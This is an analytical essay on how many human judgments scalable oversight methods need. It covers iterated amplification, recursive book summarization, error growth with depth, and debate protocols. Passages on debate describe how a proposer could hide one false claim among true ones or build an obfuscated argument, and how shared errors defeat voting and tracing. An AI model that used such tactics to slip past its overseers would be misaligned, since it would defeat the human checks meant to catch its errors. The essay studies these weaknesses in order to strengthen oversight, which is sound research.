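Let c be the cost of running the learner for one episode, C the cost of one act of oversight, and f the label fraction. The average cost of an episode is

c + fC

Oversight costs no more than running the learner as long as fC ≤ c, which means

f ≤ c / C

The affordable label fraction is therefore roughly the cost of running the learner for one episode divided by the cost of one act of oversight. This assumes equal spending on the two, which is only a convenient standard. If a developer wants oversight to add only 10 percent to the cost of running the learner, the fraction is ten times smaller. In Christiano's other cost formula, N + 1000F, a label costs as much as 1,000 episodes, so the affordable fraction with equal spending is 0.1 percent.

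Suppose an episode costs a tenth of a cent in computing. If a person who earns $30 an hour takes a minute to judge one, each label costs 50 cents, as much as 500 episodes. If an earlier agent does the judging instead, using 30 model calls that each cost as much as one episode, a label costs three cents.

| Overseer | Cost of one label | Affordable label fraction | Labels in a million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
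| Person, one minute | $0.50 | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| Earlier agent, 30 model calls | $0.03 | 3.3% | 33,000 |

Replacing the person with the agent raises the affordable fraction of judged episodes almost 17-fold, and cheaper computing would widen the gap. If computing cost a tenth as much, the person could judge only 0.02 percent of episodes for the same relative cost, but the agent could still judge one in 30 because its costs would fall along with the learner's.

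Label efficiency is less urgent with recursion but still necessary, because 29 of every 30 episodes have no label. Judging every episode would raise the bill for a million episodes from $2,000 to $31,000, and a learner that could use only labeled episodes would waste nearly all its practice. The overseer also has to be expensive to be useful, since its extra calls make it more capable than the agent it judges.

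The three-cent price depends on distillation, which turns each slow overseer into a fast agent before the next stage. Without it, each of the 30 calls would go to a helper that makes 30 calls of its own, for 930 in total. Those calls would cost 93 cents, more than the person costs. A third level would raise the price to about $28.

Training a whole series of agents also costs money. If all of them needed the same amount of training, ten agents would cost ten times as much as one. If each needed a fifth as much training as the next one, all the earlier agents together would add about 25 percent to the cost of training the last one.

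### The person as coordinator

Iterated amplification keeps a person in the overseer at every stage, which makes labels more expensive. If someone makes four one-minute decisions to answer a question with the model's help, the answer costs $2, and the affordable fraction drops to 0.05 percent. In the experiments for *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano and colleagues handed most of the person's work to the human predictor. Four processes run in parallel:

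1. A program picks a question, and the person answers it with help from the main model. The person asks a subquestion, sees the model's answer, asks another, and eventually answers the original question. The program records each of these decisions.
2. The human predictor trains on the records. It learns to produce the subquestion or final answer that the person would have given at each point.
3. The human predictor takes the person's place and answers new questions with the main model's help.
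4. The main model trains to give those final answers directly, without any subquestions.

Only the first process takes human time, while the third produces the main model's training data.

One of the tasks, permutation powering, can be pictured as following slips of paper through a row of 64 numbered lockers. Each locker contains a slip with the number of the next locker to open, and no two slips have the same number. The question might be which locker you reach from locker 5 after following 13 slips. To answer it, a person asks the model where six slips lead from locker 5 and gets 40, then asks where six slips lead from locker 40 and gets 17. The person then looks up the slip in locker 17, finds the number 22, and gives that as the answer.

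The person never has to work out where a chain of six slips leads. Questions about two or three slips can be answered by looking up single slips, so the main model can learn those answers before it is able to help. It can then help with chains of four to seven slips, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63. The same rule for splitting a chain works at every length, so a predictor that has learned it from short chains can also use it on long ones.

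But the predictor can't learn everything from early records. The main model starts out answering at random, and the program that played the person replied with a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. A predictor trained only on records from this period would have many nonsensical subanswers and few good ones to learn to combine. As with the Atari agents, labeling has to continue as the model changes.

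The main model learns from answers it helped produce, which could make training unstable. The researchers therefore used an average of the model's recent versions, instead of the latest one, to answer the subquestions. Early tests suggested this made training steadier.

The person's decisions can also be chosen selectively instead of sampled at random. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger suggested that the model could stand in for the person more often when it is more confident. Suppose a question is split in two, and each part is split again, for five rounds. Splitting everything by hand takes 31 decisions. If a second model could predict which half of each split the main model is more likely to get wrong, the person could follow only that half and make five decisions. But as with the reward models that share a blind spot, a mistake that neither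 model flags would never reach the person.

### Results on five puzzles

Christiano and colleagues used five tasks, each with a large set of facts and many possible questions about them. The table's last column shows how often the experiment used the program that stood in for the person.

| Task | Typical question | How the program splits it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of two others? | Find the values of both, then look up the result of combining them | 6,000 |
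| Permutation powering | Where do 13 slips lead from locker 5? | Follow half the chain, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the total value of all six-digit binary codes that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the totals | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the labeled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
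| Shortest path | How many links separate two points in a network? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

Ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples. Even at ten million, amplification used 420 to 1,700 times fewer labels. At a minute per label, providing the labels for amplification would take 100 to 400 hours, while providing ten million would take 83 years of full-time work.

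The main model did not learn from fewer answers, but the human predictor supplied the ones that an outside expert would otherwise have had to provide. By the end of training, each batch contained at least 3,200 questions, and a run had at least 100,000 batches. The model trained on each answer about ten times, so a run would involve about 32 million different questions if every batch were the final size, though the earlier batches were smaller.

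The two tasks that needed the most calls, union find and shortest path, also have the most complicated rules for splitting a question. For shortest path, the full rule includes choosing between two candidate first steps, checking that both are linked to the starting point, and asking which is closer to the goal. Five tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but this one fits the theory of preference learning, in which the number of labels needed depends on how complicated the person's contribution is.

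Amplification learned the tasks modestly slower than supervised learning at worst, but it took about twice as much computation per question. Producing an answer requires three to ten calls each to the main model and the human predictor, and the main model then trains on the answer about ten times, so producing answers and training on them take about the same amount of computation. This fits ALBA's rule for computation, with one overseen answer for every ten passes through the learner and an overseer that uses roughly ten times as much computation as one pass. Another computer generated the answers while the main model trained, so the extra computation didn't make the runs longer.

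The model processed each set of facts once and reused the result for every question and subquestion about it. This shortcut made training about ten times faster, and the doubling would have been harder to achieve without it. The same reuse could help a person who asks 20 questions about one contract, but it would help much less if every subquestion needed a different document.

For permutation powering, the researchers also measured accuracy separately for chains of different lengths. The main model was always slightly less accurate than the combination of predictor and helpers that it imitated. That combination was slightly less accurate than the main model was on chains half as long, because it needs several correct subanswers. For example, if the main model gets 99 percent of the short chains right and the combination needs two of those answers, both will be right about 98 percent of the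 time.

### A different kind of label

The labels in these experiments were demonstrated steps. Each one was the next subquestion or the final answer, so it can contain much more information than a comparison. A subquestion of five symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which is typical of these puzzles, can carry up to

5 × log₂ 20 ≈ 22 bits

compared with one bit for a comparison. Much of a subquestion is predictable, so the real figure is lower, but 7,000 demonstrated steps are clearly not equivalent to 7,000 comparisons.

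Amplification also needs few labels for a different reason. A person can recognize a good backflip without being able to do one, and the simulated hopper learned the movement through practice, guided by 900 such judgments. In the amplification experiments, nobody judged the main model's answers, and it wasn't trained to maximize a reward. It needed few labels because a single step is simpler than a complete answer and the model's own earlier answers supplied the rest. The puzzle results therefore don't show that a few thousand comparisons would be enough in recursive oversight, and the Atari results don't show that a few thousand demonstrated steps would be.

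Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to combine the two methods. The person and the model's copies would judge behavior together, and their verdicts would train a reward model. The savings from the two methods overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied. Suppose the reward model needs 5,000 verdicts and each takes four human decisions, for a total of 20,000. If the human predictor also needs 20,000 decisions before it can replace the person, training is over by the time the predictor is ready, so the predictor saves no human decisions. A human predictor is useful when the overseer has to produce far more labels than the predictor needs to learn from.

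### Whether real tasks would show the same saving

Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more labels, since predicting a person's decisions might take a high-quality language model. But they expected decomposition to remain much easier to learn than the whole task, because splitting up a task with the model's help is strictly easier than solving it without help.

The coordinator's role is no harder to perform than solving the problem alone, since anyone who can do that can ignore the model's answers. But that doesn't mean the role takes fewer labels to learn. Much of a mechanic's skill in finding the cause of an engine noise is knowing what to check next, so a model that had learned that would have learned most of the job. In other tasks, the steps are hard to demonstrate at all. A person can tell at once whether a melody sounds sad, but would struggle to break the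 question into useful parts. A few thousand direct labels might teach a model to recognize sad music more readily than any number of demonstrated steps.

The predictor must also handle more kinds of questions than the original task suggests. To compare two transit plans, it must be able to split questions about ticket sales, construction noise and interest rates. In the locker puzzle, one rule covered every subquestion, and the researchers could use a ready-made mix of questions that included all the necessary subquestions. On a real task, the designers would have to build that mix themselves.

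According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the experiments used a program in place of a person because a real person would have introduced complications that the team was not yet ready to take on. A program follows the same rule every time and never loses track of a subanswer. Two people might split the same question differently, and a predictor trained on both would need more examples to learn either approach. The program could also look up basic facts that were always correct, such as the number on a slip, whereas a transit planner who looks up last year's passenger numbers may get a wrong figure.

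The 420-fold saving also depends on the supervised baseline, which needed tens of millions of examples partly because the network started with no knowledge. A pretrained model might learn some of these tasks directly from far fewer examples, which would shrink the saving even if amplification needed no more labels than before.

In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) proposed using high-school mathematics to test whether learning to decompose problems improves on supervised learning. In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested whether splitting questions is easier to learn than answering them. They had GPT-3.5 demonstrate both skills, then trained Vicuna, a smaller language model, on one or the other. The table shows scores out of 100 on grade-school math problems and on questions about short texts.

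| Model that splits the question | Model that answers | Math | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 |
| Vicuna, no extra training | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 |
| Vicuna, trained to split | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, no extra training | 28.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained to answer | 49.0 | 13.4 |

The reading results support the idea that splitting questions is easier to learn than answering them. Training closed nearly all of the gap between Vicuna and GPT-3.5 at splitting questions, but made Vicuna worse at answering them. The math results are less clear, because Vicuna could already split math problems almost as well as GPT-3.5. Training Vicuna to answer math problems raised its score by 21 points, but it remained far behind GPT-3.5.

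Wu and colleagues also tested whether the skills carry over to another subject. Vicuna trained to split math problems scored 51.1 on reading, which closes almost half of the gap. When trained to split reading problems, it scored 63.2 on math, barely better than without training. Training it to answer questions in one subject made its answers in the other much worse, with scores of 8.0 on reading and 11.3 on math. Training the coordinator therefore seems to transfer better, or at least to do less harm.

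But the study compares how well a small model can copy two skills, splitting questions and answering them, not how few human labels each one takes. The training sets contained 7,500 math problems and 77,400 reading questions. The researchers think answering is hard to copy because it needs a lot of knowledge, which may not fit in a smaller model, and more labels wouldn't remove that limit. The splitting model also wrote all its subquestions in advance, so it never had to respond to a helper's answers. The human predictor does have to respond to them, which is why it must keep learning.

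Newer evidence suggests that a pretrained model can learn to coordinate from about 1,000 demonstrations. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) describe a system for texts too long for a language model to read at once. As coordinator, the model writes code that cuts up the text, calls a copy of itself or another model on the pieces, and combines the results. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 1,000 demonstrations of the coordinating role only, assuming that an ordinary reasoning model is already a good enough helper. The trained model's performance on four other tasks rose by a median of 28 percent.

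A 480-billion-parameter model provided the demonstrations, and the researchers filtered them before training. A person would probably be less consistent than the model, and bad demonstrations would be harder to filter out on tasks that nobody can grade. The result is good evidence that the coordinator's role can be learned from few demonstrations, but we can infer little from it about how many demonstrations people would have to provide.

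People can also explain how to split a task, which may take far less of their time than demonstrating it thousands of times. On a set of long reasoning problems, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 percent alone, 50.6 percent when it could call copies of itself, and 65.6 percent when it also had written hints on how to divide the problems. On the computer science problems, letting it call copies without hints lowered the score from 40.4 to 11.0 percent, and adding the hints raised it to 46.0 percent. Someone still has to know a good way to divide the problem, which is easier for an exam question than for a new kind of research.

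Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that nobody can label directly, so the size of the saving over direct labels hardly matters. The method depends on whether people can supply the decisions it needs. If each decision took ten minutes of thought, 24,000 of them would take 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, which a laboratory could afford. If a realistic task needed a hundred times as many, they would take 200 years of work, and the predictor would have to learn much more from each one.

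Some of those decisions also require value judgments, which the puzzles did not. In the locker puzzle, the final step was to repeat the number on a slip. To combine the answers about two transit plans, a person has to decide how much disruption today is worth a cheaper system in 20 years, or how to weigh faster trains against a neighborhood that loses its bus. Christiano and colleagues hoped the model would learn such judgments along with the rest of the task. But a predictor could learn to ask every sensible question about a transit plan and still weigh the answers differently from the person it imitates, and the main model would then learn that weighting as part of the correct answer.

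## Recursive oversight with human raters, and how errors grow with depth

The 2018 amplification experiments used a program in place of a person. OpenAI later tried a related scheme with human raters, on a task that breaks into steps less neatly than a puzzle. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. The raters never had to read a novel, because they could read the model's summaries of short passages instead. Each label therefore took far less work, but most of the finished summaries were much worse than ones people wrote, and mistakes in the short summaries carried over into the long ones.

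### A tree of summaries

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the training books averaged over 100,000 words. A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarized each one in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries at a time, and the model summarized each group, producing about 20 new summaries per book. This continued until a single summary covered the whole book, usually after three rounds of summarizing summaries. Wu and colleagues call the passages height 0, the first round above them height 1, and so on. The model also saw earlier summaries from the same round, which gave it some idea of the story so far.

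The program decided how to split the task, which a person does in iterated amplification. The raters wrote example summaries for the model to imitate and compared pairs of the model's summaries to train a reward model. Above height 0, they read the model's summaries from lower heights instead of the book. One model learned to work at every height, since the task was always to shorten some text.

Training began with summaries of the opening passages of each book. Once those looked reasonable, the researchers added the first height 1 task, and later the rest of the tree. Starting higher in the tree would have wasted the raters' time, because nobody can write a good summary of incoherent summaries.

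### What the labels cost

A rater took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. Raters usually made three comparisons per passage, so the reading time was shared among them. In practice, a comparison took 1.8 minutes and a written summary took 6.5.

Labelers took over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it. Wu and colleagues estimate that labeling whole books directly would cost over 50 times more per data point. They collected about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons. In the same time, labelers could have covered at most 2,000 whole books, which at 13 hours per book is up to 26,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work.

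The 50-fold saving is per label, and a label on one passage probably teaches a model less about summarizing books than a label on a whole book. The researchers didn't train a model on whole-book labels. They thought this would probably fail with simple methods, since the model would have to connect each summary to an extremely long text. The saving also shrinks if one reader supplies several labels. Someone who read a book once and wrote ten summaries of it would need about 22 hours, or 2.2 hours per summary, roughly nine times as long as a 15-minute task in the tree. Raters found it hard to write several distinct summaries of the same book, but comparing a model's summaries of a book they had already read would be easier.

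A hundred thousand labels is also a lot compared with the amount of practice, since a reinforcement learning run lasted at most 200,000 episodes of one summary each. The Atari agents, by contrast, received one judgment for every 9,100 steps. Splitting the task reduced the work needed for each label, but the experiment didn't show that a model could learn to summarize books from few labels.

The study also compared the two kinds of label, using a smaller model and only the opening passages. Training on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 written summaries. With 20,000 labels in each set, the mixed set was clearly better, although a written summary can contain thousands of times as much information as a comparison. At the speeds above, the larger mixed set would take about 1,380 hours to collect, compared with 2,170 hours for written summaries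 alone.

### From the opening to the whole book

One version of the model practiced only on the first height 1 task in each book and the 10 to 13 passages below it, about a twentieth of a typical book. It summarized whole books about as well as versions trained on the full tree. On BookSum, a benchmark for book summaries, it scored slightly higher on one measure of word overlap with reference summaries (43.2 compared with 41.5). This is encouraging for recursive oversight, because labels from the part of the task that takes raters little effort were enough to teach the part that takes much more. But summarizing a summary is very similar to summarizing a passage, while the steps in a task like planning a transit system are much less alike.

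Training on the full tree also gave disappointing results, so matching them was not a demanding test. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers couldn't explain why, but they had tuned the large models very little and couldn't rule out a bug. Labels higher in the tree may also have been worse, since raters agreed less often when working from less coherent summaries.

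For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15 percent a 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. Wu and colleagues describe this as matching human quality for about 5 percent of books, which would be two of the 40. On average, the model's summaries were far below the human standard, and they often read like lists of events.

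### When a model works on its own output

Above height 0, the model's input is its own writing, so training that changes how it writes also causes a distribution shift in its input. Suppose an early version uses characters' names in every sentence, and raters prefer smoother summaries with more pronouns. Each new passage summary is clear by itself. But at height 1 the model has learned to combine summaries full of names, so it may now merge two women into one character. This error can occur even though no rater made a mistake and the model got better at the task they were judging.

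The effect is stronger higher in the tree, where the input has passed through the model more times. The researchers didn't measure the effect systematically, but they found that further training on passages usually improved summaries at height 1, so the change in input can also help. Still, each improvement at the bottom makes the labels collected above it slightly less representative.

Mistakes also accumulate. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than any individual step, partly because raters judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model saw too little of the chapter to know this and called it a marriage proposal. A height 1 summary that repeats the proposal is faithful to its input, so a rater following the instructions should approve it. The researchers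 wanted raters and the model to consult the original text when necessary, but the model's short context made this difficult.

### How a rare failure becomes a common one

Errors could compound in a similar way in ALBA, as Christiano warned. When an overseer makes many calls to a weaker agent, a failure that is rare in the agent can be common in the overseer.

Suppose each level makes ten calls to the level below, and there are three levels of calls. One answer at the top then depends on 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 calls at the bottom. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the final answer, a failure rate of p at the bottom gives

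chance of failure at the top = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1000p

The approximation holds when 1000p is small. For a failure rate of 1 percent at the top, p must be about 0.01/1000, or 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low takes about 300,000 randomly sampled cases with no errors, three times as many labels as the whole book project collected.

| Levels of calls | Calls at the bottom | Failures at the top if 1 in 1,000 calls fails | Bottom rate needed for 1% at the top | Clean checks needed |
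|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

If people could judge the final answers, finding no failures in 300 of them would be enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 percent. Recursive oversight is meant for tasks where they can't, so they have to make a huge number of easy judgments instead.

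The calculation is too pessimistic for tasks where many mistakes don't affect the final answer. Most details in a novel, for example, are dropped long before the final summary. If only one in 100 errors at the bottom level affected the top answer, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be low enough, and 3,000 clean checks would be enough. But in a mathematical proof or a computer program, a single wrong step can make the whole thing worthless.

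### Redundancy, cross-checks and tracing

The simplest defense is redundancy. Suppose five copies of a model answer every bottom question and the majority wins. If each copy is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are wrong is about

10 × 0.01³ = 1 in 100,000

That is the rate the three-level example needs. Showing that a single copy fails at most 1 percent of the time takes only 300 checks with no failures, so five times as much computing at the bottom level replaces a thousand times as much checking.

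*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a more flexible voting method. The program keeps asking a language model for the next step until one answer is ahead by a fixed number of votes. The lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Suppose each step has two possible answers and each vote is right 90 percent of the time. The chance that the wrong answer is first to lead by k votes is 1/(1 + 9ᵏ). A lead of six is enough to finish 1,000 steps with 99 percent reliability, and a lead of nine is enough for a million. The million-step result measures success but doesn't show how many human labels a comparable system would need on a task that people have to judge.

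Cross-checks compare answers reached in different ways. A model planning a transit system could estimate the number of passengers twice, once by adding up the passengers on each line and once by adding up the passengers in each hour of the day. If the totals differ, at least one is wrong, and people can concentrate on those cases. According to *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical study, such checks can make errors shrink with depth instead of growing. But its mathematical model does not cover debates in which an agent is persuasive and confidently wrong.

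When someone does find a bad answer, they can trace it to its source by checking the ten answers that went into it, finding the wrong one, and checking the ten below that. In the three-level example this takes at most 30 checks instead of 1,000, and correcting the faulty step gives the model a label for the step it got wrong. Wu and colleagues note that people can use their tree to trace a doubtful fact back to the book.

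All three defenses work only if errors are at least partly independent. Suppose each copy is still wrong 1 percent of the time, but on one question in 1,000 every copy makes the same mistake. Voting removes nearly all the other errors but not the shared ones. Across 1,000 calls, the top answer is wrong 63 percent of the time, however many copies vote. To confirm that shared errors are rarer than 1 in 100,000, people would again have to check 300,000 cases.

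Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes because they had the same training and are given the same text. Five copies that read only the passage from *Pride and Prejudice* might all wrongly report a marriage proposal. A cross-check also fails if both calculations start from the same wrong figure. Tracing fails if the faulty step looks right to the person checking it, as the proposal might to a rater who has read only the passage. Giving one copy the whole chapter would probably help more than adding five more copies with the same passage.

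### How often a debate needs a human judgment

In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides who is right. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) works out how often the person has to be consulted. One system, the proposer, writes out its whole argument. The other, the challenger, points to a step it considers wrong, and the person judges only that step. For a legal contract, the person would have to read only a fixed number of sentences, whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand.

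People often disagree about a step, so a more realistic version has the proposer predict how they will judge it. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, the proposer might predict that 75 percent of people would find a serious flaw in one study. If the challenger objects, raters judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 percent. The number of judgments grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final answer depends on errors in these predictions. If no prediction is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of a given final answer changes by at most about K points.

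The number doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol give

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million judgments

for one disputed step. The protocol needs so many because it tests the proposer's prediction to within a sixth of a percentage point. The researchers chose the constants to make a proof work, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones, so this isn't a forecast of what debate would cost. It does show that a constant number of judgments need not be a small one.

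The bound is also for a single debate. Training would involve debates on many questions, and the theorem doesn't limit how many. It assumes that both systems can already predict human judgments, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect them to learn from pretraining and from the debates. After training, the systems still debate, but no person takes part. The user trusts the proposer's answer unless the challenger finds a flaw.

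*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose an answer comes from a calculation with s elementary steps. The proposer writes down the result of each step, and the challenger names a wrong one. The judge reads the location of that step, its result and its two inputs, which takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million steps. In general, the number can't be much smaller. A judge who reads b bits can reach at most 2ᵇ different places, so an answer that depends on n separate facts requires reading at least log₂ n bits. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they count bits read rather than human labels.

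A real challenger may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. For example, a proposer could claim that a very large number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that none of them contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor might be practically impossible. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

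*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by having the challenger estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the false one. The proposer then has to pick a claim and show that the challenger's estimate is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the proposer gains little by hiding it. A person judges only the claim that remains in the last round.

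The method works only for stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the claims can't change the conclusion much. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the definition of stability that had made the original main theorem wrong. The method's guarantee also weakens with depth. An honest proposer is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors and d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. If the rewards of individual debates vary by about 1, measuring an average that small could take around 256², or 65,000, debates, each of which would need a human judgment at the end.

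*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how depth makes errors harder to catch. The proposer divides its claim into smaller ones and states which are true. The challenger picks one at random, using calculated probabilities, and the proposer divides that claim in turn. After d levels, a person judges the claim that is left. Each run therefore takes one human judgment and has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a wrong answer.

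If a conclusion requires all ten of its supporting claims to be true, ρ is 10, because the proposer can hide one false claim among nine true ones. With three such levels, the chance of catching the error is 1 in 1,000, as in the earlier example with 1,000 calls. Errors are easier to catch when the conclusion doesn't depend on every claim being true. If the proposer claims that two-thirds of the studies on a subject support a conclusion when most do not, it must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the studies. A challenger who picks at random from the studies the proposer called supportive has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one, so ρ is 4. If the proposer instead claims that 50 of 99 studies are favorable, a single mistake would reverse the majority, so the challenger can object that the argument is too sensitive, and the proposer loses.

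The table shows about how many runs, and so how many human judgments, it takes to catch a wrong answer with 95 percent probability.

| Levels | All ten claims must hold | Two-thirds support a majority claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 11 |
| 2 | 300 | 47 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 190 |

Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions. Their limit counts the challenger's questions together with the judge's, so people don't necessarily have to answer all of them. A challenger that predicts human answers well could do most of the searching itself. The 2023 protocol needs only one human judgment for this kind of problem when judgments are consistent, but the debaters have to work through every branch of the argument.

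These protocols do not allow for a judge who is wrong on some questions, a problem the 2023 study left open. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong verdicts can greatly increase the number of mistakes a learner makes when it sees only the judge's verdict on each debate, never the correct answer. In some problems, the best learner makes m mistakes if all the verdicts are right, but on the order of m × k if k of them are wrong. With m = 50 and k = 20, that is about 1,000. A learner that sees ordinary labels, 20 of them wrong, would make about 100 mistakes by the corresponding formula, ignoring constants. These are worst cases, and practical problems may be easier. Still, it matters more that human judgments are right when a method uses few of them.

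### Experiments with several levels

Experiments on multi-level oversight have mostly measured whether the final judgment is right, not how many labels training takes. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, also measured human time. Thirty-two people answered multiple-choice exam questions, judged other people's answers, judged critiques of those answers, and so on. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 66 percent for direct answers to 94 percent at the third level of critique, and the time per question stayed at about 14 to 15 minutes. However, a third-level judgment builds on six earlier pieces of work. A majority vote among seven direct answers, which takes similar effort, reached 86 percent.

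When an AI system does the earlier work, only the last judgment takes human time. The researchers tested this with two sizes of the language model Qwen on harder questions. The table shows how often people chose the right answer.

| Task and model | No help | Two AI answers | With critiques | With critiques of the critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 7 billion parameters | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
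| Math, 72 billion parameters | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7 billion parameters | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72 billion parameters | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Seeing the AI answers helped a great deal, and a first round of critiques usually helped a little more. Adding critiques of the critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. The scores are consistent with a test of 64 questions, so these changes amount to one to five questions and could easily be chance. They are not good evidence that a person's judgment keeps improving with more levels of critique.

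The researchers also left out questions that the model always got wrong, where its answers and critiques would be most likely to share a mistake. A separate test with AI critics suggests that shared mistakes could be a serious problem. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model chose correctly 55.5 percent of the time when it reviewed one right and one wrong answer, but found the right answer only 1.1 percent of the time when both were wrong.

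*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models a chain in which trusted weak systems help align stronger ones, which then do the same for still stronger ones. The chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step. With five steps that each succeed 90 percent of the time, it is 59 percent. Adding a step narrows the gap in ability at each step but creates another opportunity to fail, so there is a number of steps that makes success most likely. The analysis includes no count of human labels.

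*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is closer to training, since it tests whether debate helps a weaker judge reward a stronger model more accurately. It compares debate with showing the judge either the answer alone or an argument from one side. The tasks have verifiable answers, and the measure is again accuracy.

Commercial practice also provides little evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols (methods such as debate and amplification) in production. Li and colleagues do mention a similar arrangement in large-scale training for mathematics, where one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism.
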